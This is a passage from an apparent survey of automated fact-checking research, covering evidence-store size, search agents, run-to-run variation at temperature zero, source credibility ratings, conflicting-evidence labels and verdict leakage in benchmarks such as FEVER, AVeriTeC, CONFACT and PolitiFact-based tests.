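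Whether "not enough information" is the right label for a claim depends on the evidence store. It is right for the claim that the Lindmoor tunnel is four kilometres long when the store contains only the newspaper article, but wrong once someone adds an engineering report that gives the length. Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators to use the label only if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim. If an annotator applied this correctly, the label holds for the full snapshot and for any selection of passages from it, so moving from 46 passages to 20.8 million should not change the right answer. The larger store does give the verifier many passages about the right person or film that do not settle the claim, and these seem to lead it to a definite verdict. A search of the whole web could change the right answer, just as a search of all of PubMed can for SciFact claims.

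Wikipedia may justify some of the 48 definite verdicts, because annotators could not read all of it and may have missed evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports a re-examination of 618 claims that competing systems had got wrong, which found 87 claims labelled "not enough info" that Wikipedia did support or refute, and only three wrong labels among the other claims. The sample favoured claims that many systems had got wrong, so the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether evidence justified the 48 verdicts, so they can't tell how many were overconfident.

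Independent evidence also shows that related passages mislead verifiers. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained the same small verifier on SciFact several times, changing only the evidence in its "not enough information" examples. They then tested each version on 54 examples whose evidence was related to the claim but, according to human reviewers, did not settle it. The version trained with only a "no evidence" marker in those examples labelled none of the 54 correctly. The version trained with unrelated passages labelled 22% correctly and called 57% supported. The version trained with passages that closely resembled the claim but didn't settle it labelled 69% correctly. Qiu and colleagues also report that a general language model handled such cases well until it was trained on the empty marker. So Pavlíček and colleagues' model, which had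 no such training, may have failed for another reason.

This makes gains from gold evidence harder to interpret, including the 14 to 22 points that Usmanova and colleagues measured. If the gold condition gives unsettled claims no evidence, or passages chosen for other claims, part of the gain may come from making it easier to abstain on those claims rather than from better evidence for claims that can be settled.

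### Where AVeriTeC's evidence disappears

Results on AVeriTeC differed, with most of the loss on claims labelled refuted. The next table groups the errors on all claims with gold evidence by the first point where some of that evidence was missing. It covers all three datasets, but the whole increase in errors came from AVeriTeC.

| First gap in the gold evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
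| Missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not among the candidates | 0 | 28 |
| Among the candidates but not in the packet | 2 | 3 |
| No gap, but a wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Missing pages don't explain all the new errors. On the 39 AVeriTeC claims with every cited page in the archive, the number of correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13, a larger relative drop than on the 60 claims that lacked at least one page (38 to 23). The search also had to find the archived pages, and all the cited pages reached the packet for only six claims. Even then, the packet might have contained the wrong part of a page, because the team counted a page as found if any passage from it arrived.

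The text also changed, from the annotators' short answers, some of which gave away the verdict, to ordinary web pages. The 29-point drop on AVeriTeC therefore reflects the larger store, the missing pages and the loss of the annotators' help, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Neither store reproduces the live web, where a checker would also find pages published after the claim and text written to mislead it.

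### Letting the checker search again

Another search may find evidence that the first one missed. Pavlíček and colleagues tried three main ways of deciding when and how to search again.

- The gate asks the model after each search whether the packet is enough and, if not, what is missing. For the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", suppose the packet shows that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder. The model can then ask which country Alder is in.
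- The ledger starts with up to three questions, searches for each, and allows one follow-up query for every question that remains open.
- The tool agent chooses its own steps. It can search, read, rerank, and decide which passages to give the verifier, with up to six searches per claim.

In the small stores, none of the three improved accuracy, as expected when the first search already finds everything. A fourth method, which planned a chain of dependent questions, lost 14 to 23 points there, partly because the model often failed to produce the structured replies the method required.

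Extra searching had room to help with the full stores, because the single search had missed complete evidence that was in the store for 19 Wikipedia claims. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its second row is an exact repeat of the single search.

| Full stores | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | about 1 |
| Single search, repeated | 66.0 | 51.6 | 38.0 | about 1 |
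| Gate | 65.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 63.0 | 57.0 | 37.0 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 | 7.7 to 10.9 |

No method came close to recovering what the checker had lost when it moved to the full stores. The gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims in any dataset. The tool agent completed it less often than the single search did. It found complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims but kept it in the packet for only 85, compared with 109 for the single search. Where the agent's accuracy was higher, much of the gain came from claims labelled "not enough information", so it may have been better at abstaining than at finding evidence.

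About a hundred claims per dataset were too few to reliably detect a gain of a few points. The team had also used all 293 claims while developing the checker, which may have biased the comparison in either direction, so they tested the single search and the agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The single search got 55.7% right and the agent 54.2%, and the 95% interval for the agent's effect runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.1. That rules out a large benefit on this kind of claim, at least for this small model. The team did not run a similar check for AVeriTeC, where the agent had looked most promising.

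### Identical requests with different verdicts

The two single-search rows in the table should be identical, because the team set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a model at temperature zero should always pick the most likely next token (a word or part of one), so the same input should give the same output. Yet with the full stores, the verifier received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims and changed its verdict on 32. With the small stores, it changed its verdict on 20 of 293.

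Many of these changes cancelled out, but accuracy still moved by as much as five points. The tool agent scored four points higher than the first single-search run on FEVER and five points lower on FEVER 2.0. The repeated single-search run happened to match the agent's accuracy exactly on both of these Wikipedia datasets.

Pavlíček and colleagues suspect that the server's reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests contributed to the variation, but did not test this directly. When they repeated the experiment with a single loaded copy of the model, the variation nearly disappeared. The gate then gained one to four points, while the results for the ledger and the agent remained inconclusive.

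*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary across runs with different hardware and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial between 0.2 and 0.8. If the same holds here, verdicts are most likely to change when the model gives them intermediate probabilities, and a different word early in its reasoning could also change the verdict. A lead of three or four points on a hundred claims, measured in one run, is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

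### Studies in which search agents helped

The search methods that Pavlíček and colleagues tested relied on prompts alone, and training may make a difference. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to write questions, search AVeriTeC's fixed store, answer the questions and give a verdict. They rewarded the models for correct labels and for questions and answers that resembled the annotators'. The table compares this agent's accuracy with that of HerO, an earlier checker with a fixed sequence of steps, when both used the same underlying models.

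| Underlying model | HerO | Trained agent | Agent rewarded only for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 61.0% | 68.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.8% | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 68.2% | 69.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.2% |

The agent's lead is large only for the smallest model, where HerO does no better than a program that always answers "refuted". For the 8-billion-parameter model, the lead is about one point, too small to mean much. Without rewards for good questions and answers (last column), the agent fell behind HerO on three of the four models. A correct final label gives the model little information about which of its searches were useful.

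*EAVer* also reports gains from a trained agent. Its model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 1,447 example investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen the correct labels. On FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels, the agent reached a macro-F1 of 74.1%, compared with 69.3% for FIRE, which decides for each claim whether to search again. But the test scores only the claims that match one in the human list, and FIRE's claims matched far less often, so the two systems were partly graded on different claims. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.2% without searching, which suggests that much of the agent's improvement came from learning to judge claims rather than from searching.

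Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, found a much larger benefit, but they compared searching with not searching. Their agent could send any number of queries to a separate web-search model. Searching raised a GPT-4 model's macro-F1 on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact from 58.9% to 71.7%, averaged over five runs. On FEVER 2.0, the same model scored 84.7% without search and 84.6% with it, while GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.9% to 71.0% with search. They suggest that the models had already learned Wikipedia's simple facts in training, while the political statements required a range of news sources.

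The choice of evidence store strongly affected the results in Tian and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-3.5 searched a copy of Wikipedia for evidence on the political statements, it scored about 50%, compared with 59% without search. With the open web it scored between 60% and 65%, depending on the search tool. Even on the web, searching made some models worse at judging statements that didn't specify a place or a speaker. Tian and colleagues suspect that the search returned information about the wrong place, while a model without search would have assumed, usually correctly, that the statement was about the United States.

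## Unreliable sources and conflicting evidence

A checker that can search the whole web finds evidence that Wikipedia lacks, but it also finds pages that are wrong, so it has to judge whether to believe each document. Supplied-document tests don't require this judgement. In such a test, a verifier that reads the newspaper article about the Lindmoor tunnel should accept the claim that the tunnel cost 90 million euros, because the article supports it. On the open web, accepting the claim would be an error because the newspaper's figure is wrong.

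Bad evidence can reach a checker in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

- A source is wrong and nothing contradicts it. If the search returns only the newspaper article, the checker can doubt the figure only because of what it knows about the newspaper or about the price of tunnels.
- Sources disagree. The newspaper gives 90 million and the audit office 140 million, so the checker has to decide which of them is in a better position to know, or report that it can't tell.
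- Sources agree because they copied one another. A dozen websites repeat the newspaper's figure, and the checker has to notice that none of them looked at the accounts.

### Why counting pages fails

Suppose that both figures seem equally likely before the search, that a page like the newspaper's is right 70% of the time, and that the audit office is right 95% of the time. If $n$ pages arrived at 90 million independently and the audit office says 140 million, the odds in favour of 90 million are

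$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{n} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95}$$

With 13 independent pages, the odds are about 3,200 to 1 in favour of 90 million. If 12 of the pages are copies of the other one, then $n = 1$ and the odds are about 8 to 1 against. A majority vote picks 90 million in both cases. Agreement between sources is still evidence, since four independent newspapers would be enough to outweigh the audit office. But the checker has to count independent sources, and a list of search results doesn't show how many there are.

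In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or organisation. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan and colleagues, 2024) had examined the relevance and style of a text but not who published it. Language models also seem to give weight to repeated text.

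Schuster and colleagues then tested conflicts between a government agency and social media users who agreed with each other. When the users' table appeared twice, under two different names, all 13 models switched to the users' answer, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. They also switched when the same user's table appeared twice, with an average shift of 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence. When both names appeared above a single table, the models stayed with the government agency, and the average shift was 6 points. So the models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to how many users supported it.

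An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original preference. Extra training on a small Gemma model cut the effect from 33 points to 7. These models had to answer without reasoning first, so a checker that reasons about its sources may do better. But copies on real websites may be harder to spot than identical tables, because websites reword what they copy.

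### CONFACT and the value of knowing the source

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies conflicts in real search results. The researchers started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, 566 of them from AVeriTeC. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 then judged three times whether each page supported or refuted the claim, one of those times from the web address alone, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

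The CONFACT dataset contains 611 claims that at least one page supported and at least one refuted. For example, the BBC and Mehr News Agency took opposite sides on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. People who read the pages confirmed a conflict for only 287 of the 611 claims, which form a second set within the dataset.

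The same people rated the credibility of each source from 1 to 5. They called mainstream news unreliable in only 27 of 619 ratings. They also trusted 69.8% of the sources flagged as unreliable by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy. Ge and colleagues therefore took their background information from MBFC. In a second version, a language model wrote a description of each outlet that MBFC didn't cover, using the results of 42 Google queries about it.

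A checker can use this information at several points. It can discard pages from outlets with low ratings before it ranks the rest. It can also add credibility to each passage's ranking score,

$$s = s_{\text{relevance}} + 0.8\, s_{\text{credibility}}$$

or give the model a description of the outlet beside each passage. The table shows macro-F1 in percent on the 287 confirmed conflicts, using MBFC's ratings, for three small models from 2024.

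| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| None, majority vote over passages | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Discard pages from low-rated outlets | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Show the outlet's description to the model | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

Showing the models a description of each outlet helped all three a little. Discarding pages made almost no difference, and changing the ranking made the results worse. Ge and colleagues explain that the new ranking can replace a relevant passage with a useless one from a more credible outlet. Reducing a paragraph about an outlet to a single number also loses information.

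The gains are small for a test with only 51 true claims. Ge and colleagues write that background information raised Llama's macro-F1 by ten points on the larger set, but their results table doesn't show this. Llama's best score there is 69.3% with background information and 68.5% without it.

Majority voting has the highest accuracy of any method without source information, 82.9%, and the lowest macro-F1. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 82.2% of these claims, and the voting method evidently answers "no" to nearly all of them. No method that uses source information exceeds 82.9%, and the only advantage of these methods is that they recognise some of the true claims.

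People had trouble with these claims too. Four researchers in language processing judged a sample of 20 and were right about half the time, often answering "unsure". MBFC's descriptions raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Each condition had at most 40 answers, so changing a single answer would have shifted accuracy by more than that.

### Misleading pages from Reddit

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a dataset for testing how automated fact-checkers perform when a search returns misleading pages. The dataset contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with PolitiFact's verdicts reduced to "true" or "false". For evidence, the team used Google to find up to ten Reddit posts per claim, 16,331 in all. GPT-4 then judged each claim from one post at a time. The team labelled a post "supporting" if GPT-4's verdict was right,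 "misleading" if it was wrong, and "irrelevant" if the post didn't help to settle the claim. By this method, 16% of the posts were supporting, 11% misleading and 72% irrelevant.

The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, the model's input includes one of the posts collected for the claim it is judging.

| Evidence | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
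|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 67.3 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Best match from all posts | 56.7 | 64.8 | 70.1 | 59.4 | 59.1 |
| Five best matches | 57.6 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| A post collected for the claim | 52.4 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| A misleading post only | 30.6 | 46.0 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 28.2 |

Every model did worse with Reddit posts than with no evidence. But the last row exaggerates the danger, because a post counts as "misleading" only if it had already led GPT-4 to the wrong answer, and other models from the same period were likely to make many of the same mistakes. Some of these posts are also accurate, such as one that gives job figures for 2024 when the claim was about job growth in the 2000s.

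Misleading posts can't explain most of the losses in the fourth row. They make up 11% of the collection. If the test used them in that proportion, Claude's accuracy on the other posts was about

$$\frac{0.512 - 0.11 \times 0.371}{0.89} \approx 0.53$$

which is still 21 points below its accuracy with no evidence. The same calculation gives 54% or 55% for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Mistral, also well below their scores without evidence. Irrelevant posts must therefore have done most of the damage. Zeng and colleagues counted any reply other than "true" or "false" as an error. A model that read an irrelevant post and said it couldn't tell would have lost the point, much as other verifiers did when they abstained after a poor search. The results don't show how often this happened.

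### Altering the evidence on purpose

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* measured the effect of false evidence more directly. It used professional fact-checks with the verdicts removed and damaged each article in four ways. It deleted random sentences, deleted the sentences most similar to the claim, replaced sentences with unrelated ones, or altered details in the most relevant sentences. Each change affected either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targeted. The test covered 190 claims in each of four languages.

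Altered details lowered scores the most. In English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% with the intact articles, 55.8% after the milder deletion of relevant sentences, 22.1% after the milder alteration, and 16.8% after the stronger alteration. In German, its score fell from 70.5% to 66.8% when unrelated sentences replaced 40% of the text, and to 30.5% when 40% of the relevant sentences contained altered details.

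These percentages differ from ordinary accuracy because the scoring accepted only "refuted" as correct and none of the claims was labelled "supported". They fit a denominator of 190 in every language, so they seem to be the share of all claims that a model called "refuted", including 81 German claims that were not labelled "refuted". The scores therefore can't show whether a model can tell true claims from false ones.

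The drop after an alteration may also reflect good reading. If someone changes the facts in an article so that it no longer contradicts the claim, a verifier that reads it correctly should stop answering "refuted". A supplied-document test would count the new verdict as correct, while this study counts it as an error because the claim is still false. To be marked correct in this study, a verifier would have to distrust its only source, and small models with no access to other pages had little basis for doing so.

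### Which sources models and people choose

On the open web, a checker can avoid some bad pages by choosing where to look. Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *CommunityFact*, compared the sites that models and people cited for the same claims. They used Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. A note becomes public only if enough people with differing views rate it helpful. The team derived 15,992 short claims in five languages from helpful notes written in 2025, and kept the links from each note. In an audit, independent judgements of the facts agreed with 90.3% of the claims' labels.

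On English claims about politics, note writers often cited official sites such as justice.gov and congress.gov, along with newspapers. For finance they cited Reuters, CNBC and company websites. They also used Wikipedia and posts on X. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit far more often than note writers did. Grok 4.3 drew heavily on social platforms and cited about 22 links per claim, compared with about two in a typical note.

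Singh and colleagues then gave each model the note's links as suggested places to look. In the table, overlap is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's sites matched those in the notes.

| Model | Macro-F1, own search | Macro-F1, with the note's links | Overlap, own search | Overlap, with the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.1 | 77.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
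| GPT-5 nano | 75.6 | 77.1 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The two models that moved towards the note writers' sources improved slightly, and Gemini, which didn't, showed no significant change. Singh and colleagues conclude that models verify claims better when they consult the sources people choose. Three models are too few to establish that. The labels also come from the same notes as the links, so a model that follows the links will tend to reach the note's verdict, whether or not the note is right.

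The overlap scores are also hard to compare across models. A model that cites 22 links has many more chances of a match than one that cites a single link, as GPT-5 nano typically did. A link to a Google search page doesn't identify what Gemini read, so Gemini's near-zero score may reflect how it reports its sources more than which ones it used.

All three models scored 10 to 21 macro-F1 points higher with their own web search than their best score without it. The models tested in RAGuard lost accuracy when they searched, but they could search only Reddit. The two tests also used different models and claims, but the contrast fits the earlier results on political statements, where the choice of collection determined whether searching helped.

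People sometimes prefer a program's choice of sources to a human's. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 Community Notes written by a program they ran on X over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters gave the program's notes better scores, and the tags they chose suggest they thought these notes cited better sources. The advantage in helpfulness was smallest among right-leaning raters. These ratings measure whether people find a note and its sources convincing, so they are only indirect evidence that the sources are right.

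### AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence

Sometimes a checker should leave a conflict unresolved. AVeriTeC has a label for this, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", and checkers have done very badly on it. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reported F1 scores near zero on the label for every prototype. The team then trained a separate classifier for it, which also failed, perhaps because fewer than 7% of the training claims carry the label. Usmanova and colleagues found that most of their systems scored below 0.20 and that several never used the label. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which describes a competition on claims that combine text and images, reports scores close to zero for every entrant on both conflicting and insufficient evidence.

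Ordinary accuracy gives developers little reason to improve how their checkers handle conflicting evidence. The Papelo team's paper, *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), compared versions of its checker on 200 claims. Versions that could answer only "supported" or "refuted" reached about 72% accuracy. When the checker could use all four labels, accuracy fell to 41.5%, and its F1 on conflicting evidence was 0.07. Only 7.6% of the development claims have that label, so a checker that never uses it loses little accuracy.

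Poor searching can't fully explain why models give one-sided verdicts when evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models the annotators' evidence for 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence. Four recent models still answered "supported" or "refuted" for between 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) and 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of the claims. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 29.3%. When Xu asked about the conflict separately, two of the models recognised it in about two thirds of the cases they had answered this way.

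Xu's prompt strongly encouraged the conflicting label, describing when to use it and giving three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the models chose a side for 59% to 64% of the claims. The paper contradicts itself on whether the stronger prompt also made models find conflicts where there were none, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better recognition of real conflicts. A panel of three older models also chose a side for 17% of the claims with insufficient evidence and 19% of the conflicting ones.

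One objection is that the label covers both contradictory sources and cherry-picked claims, which are different problems. When the newspaper and the audit office give different costs for the tunnel, at least one of them is wrong. But the claim "Traffic in the Lindmoor tunnel is rising", based on one year of growth after four years of decline, is cherry-picked even though every source may agree on the figures. To recognize this, the checker has to judge what impression the claim gives. Looking up the reliability of the sources can settle a contradiction, but it doesn't help with a cherry-picked claim.

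Schlichtkrull and colleagues deliberately included both when they designed AVeriTeC. But their instructions to human raters for the 2024 competition described the label only as having both supporting and refuting evidence. A rater who followed that wording could easily give the traffic claim a different label from the original annotators.

Xu also tested the models on pure contradictions, made by joining Wikipedia passages that supported and refuted the same claim. On these, gpt-oss-120b chose a side least often of the four models, although it had done so most often on AVeriTeC. This fits the objection that the label mixes two skills, but the comparison is imperfect because the passages came from before and after an edit, so choosing the newer one might be reasonable.

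Nobody knows how consistently people apply the conflicting-evidence label. AVeriTeC reports agreement between annotators only for all labels together, and Xu began an independent check but did not finish it. One of the 150 claims is "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a concern about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. Xu counts "refuted" as a mistake here, though many careful readers would choose it.

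In CONFACT, by contrast, the checker should resolve every conflict in its search results, because the dataset includes only AVeriTeC claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". A checker that reports a conflict whenever pages disagree would therefore fail CONFACT. But always backing the better source would lead a checker to fail on the claims that AVeriTeC labels as having conflicting evidence.

### The case for and against credibility ratings

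Source ratings help most when a well-informed source contradicts many poorly informed ones. For example, a fact-checker that rates the audit office above the newspaper and its copies gets the cost of the tunnel right, whereas one that counts the pages supporting each figure gets it wrong. Ratings can also correct people's habits, such as the CONFACT annotators' trust in almost anything that looked like mainstream news.

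But a rating is somebody's judgement. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their checker inherits any bias in MBFC, and that one fixed rating per outlet ignores differences between topics and periods. An automatic rating can be worse. When the question was whether the UK deficit had fallen under the Conservatives, a model-written description rated the website Tax Research UK highly reliable. The checker followed it and gave the wrong answer, although the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had supplied data for the right one.

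Schuster and colleagues object to any fixed ranking of sources. Institutions can be influenced by the interests they are supposed to oversee, and people with little power may know more about their own situation than appears in the official account. A fixed ranking can also overlook expertise. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although a ranking by type of source would put a newspaper above an individual.

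Even accurate ratings will sometimes reject a source that is right. Suppose a highly rated outlet is right about 90% of yes-or-no claims and a low-rated one about 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the low-rated outlet's share of correct answers in those disagreements is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 14\%$$

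Always following the better-rated outlet is the best simple rule, but it gives the wrong answer in one disagreement out of seven. If a local blogger had published the tunnel's invoices a year before the audit, a checker that discarded low-rated sites would have lost the only correct page. A checker that keeps the page and gives the verifier information about its source can at least take the invoices into account. In CONFACT, keeping pages and adding source information also worked better than discarding them.

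CONFACT can't measure how often ratings reject a correct source. Its labels come from fact-checkers, who probably trust many of the same outlets as MBFC's raters. If both groups wrongly dismissed the blogger, the label would be wrong, and the test would count the automated checker's mistake as a correct verdict.

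## Leaked verdicts, changing pages and the scoring of evidence

Many open-web tests use claims that journalists have already investigated, because the journalists' verdicts can serve as labels. Their articles are also on the web, so a checker may find the article that a label came from and copy its verdict. Evidence leakage occurs when the evidence includes a published verdict on the claim being tested, and it inflates the checker's score. A checker can also score unfairly low on the open web, for example because a decisive page has disappeared or a label is out of date.

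### What a search finds before anyone has checked the claim

Leakage matters more when a search can find no other evidence against a false claim, and Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this is often the case. One of their examples is a false rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before the fact-check, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding that people believed it because they wrongly assumed the vaccines used squalene harvested from sharks.

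Glockner and colleagues read fact-checks of 100 such claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that a text-based checker couldn't handle, such as claims about manipulated images, and recorded how the journalists had refuted the rest.

| How the journalists refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 |
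| Traced it to satire or another source without credibility | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

In the 49 cases in the first and third rows, the journalists needed to know where the claim came from, which isn't clear from its wording. One claim said the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts. The tax legislation behind it contains no such provision, but that refutes the claim only once somebody has established that the claim is based on this legislation. False statements by language models are probably easier to check without knowing their source, because an invented date in a biography often contradicts a page that gives the right one.

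Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for realistic test evidence. It must be enough to justify the verdict, and it must not contain information that existed only after somebody had verified the claim. Of the 16 datasets they surveyed, six used artificial false claims. The other ten used real misinformation, but none of them met both requirements.

They measured leakage in one of the ten, MultiFC, which pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google results. A program searched the evidence for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that give away a verdict. It flagged about 70% of 16,244 misinformation claims. A manual check of 100 flagged claims confirmed a leak in 97, and a check of 100 unflagged claims found one in 32. Together these figures suggest that

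$$0.70 \times 0.97 + 0.30 \times 0.32 \approx 77\%$$

of the misinformation claims came with leaked evidence.

The 100 unflagged claims also give an idea of the evidence a checker would find on a new rumour. Only 15 had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check, while 40 had evidence that supported the false claim. For 35 of those 40, that evidence was itself misinformation.

Glockner and colleagues then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from this evidence. It was right on 59.3% of the claims with detected leaks and 25.9% of the others. When they gave it only the search results, without the claim, it still scored 59.2% on the claims with leaks. The model had evidently learned to recognise verdicts in search results and made almost no use of the claim. The two groups contain different claims, but the effect remained when the researchers gave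 the model leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims.

### Curated evidence that includes the verdict

A more recent experiment deliberately supplied published verdicts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models, some with built-in reasoning or web search, to predict PolitiFact's ratings on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Their main results cover 6,137 claims. They also built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and, in a separate condition, gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. The table shows macro-F1 for a selection of models, with six summaries per claim.

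| Model | Claim alone | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Reasoning added 0.06 on average. The summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%, but averaging percentage gains gives more weight to models that started with low scores. One Llama model rose from 0.15 to 0.66, a gain of 351%. o1 rose slightly more in absolute terms, from 0.38 to 0.91, but its percentage gain was 142%.

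Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim under test was among the six in 98% of cases. A model could therefore do well by recognising the right summary and copying its label. The label also settled distinctions that evidence alone might not, such as the one between "False" and "Pants on Fire". The instructions define both as inaccurate, and "Pants on Fire" as also ridiculous. Some of the low scores without summaries must come from models guessing wrongly where PolitiFact's editors drew that line.

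DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the key limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason over it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study for general readers, repeats this conclusion. The results support it well for claims that somebody has already checked. Old rumours keep returning, so a system that can match a new wording to an existing fact-check would be useful. Web search was a much less reliable way to get the same information, even though PolitiFact's articles were online.

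But copying a verdict takes little reasoning about evidence, so the experiment can't show that the models reason well enough to check claims. A better test would give the models the documents that PolitiFact's reporters consulted, without the article or the rating.

Leakage probably also accounts for much of the gain from web search. Without the summaries, the two GPT search models linked to the original PolitiFact article in 44% and 46% of their replies, and in about 70% of the replies that contained any link. DeVerna and colleagues don't report separate scores for replies with and without that link.

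They also acknowledge that they did not test breaking news. The closest they came was the small share of claims for which the search missed the matching summary. They instructed the models to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but the models were poor at recognising these cases. If nobody has checked a claim, such a system might take its verdict from a fact-check of a similar one.

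### Why a truth label needs a date

In five of Glockner and colleagues' 100 unflagged cases, a claim that was false when fact-checkers examined it had since become accurate. True claims also become false. For example, "The Lindmoor tunnel has never closed for repairs" may be true when a researcher labels it and false two years later. A checker that finds the closure will then lose a point for a correct answer, unless the test specifies the date on which the claim should be judged.

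Pages disappear too. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues collected 8,000 fact-checking articles for AVeriTeC, 802 were already dead or behind a paywall. If a checker scores lower this year than last, the checker, the search engine or the pages may have changed, and scores also vary between identical runs. Each of the usual remedies makes the test less like real use.

| Remedy | What it controls | What it gives up |
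|---|---|---|
| Hide pages published after the claim | Later fact-checks and later events | Later evidence that a real user could consult |
| Block fact-checking sites | The most direct leaks | Any legitimate evidence on those sites |
| Archive the pages | Changing pages and search rankings | Everything outside the archive, including new events |
| Run one's own search software | The choice of engines and settings | Little realism, but the web still changes |

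A date cut-off works only if the label is also based on evidence from before that date. Suppose the audit office published the true cost of the tunnel a year after the newspaper printed 90 million euros. With a cut-off at the newspaper's date, a checker can't see the audit, and the fair answer may be "not enough information". AVeriTeC's annotators avoided this mismatch by working under the same kind of cut-off as the checkers. But Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and annotators who couldn't find the claim's date used the fact-check's date instead. About 6% of the answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

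A cut-off on search results also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used later claims for AVeriTeC's test set than for its training set, so the fact-checks could not have been in the training data of a model trained only on older text. Newer models' training data may include them, which is one reason to run a claim-only baseline.

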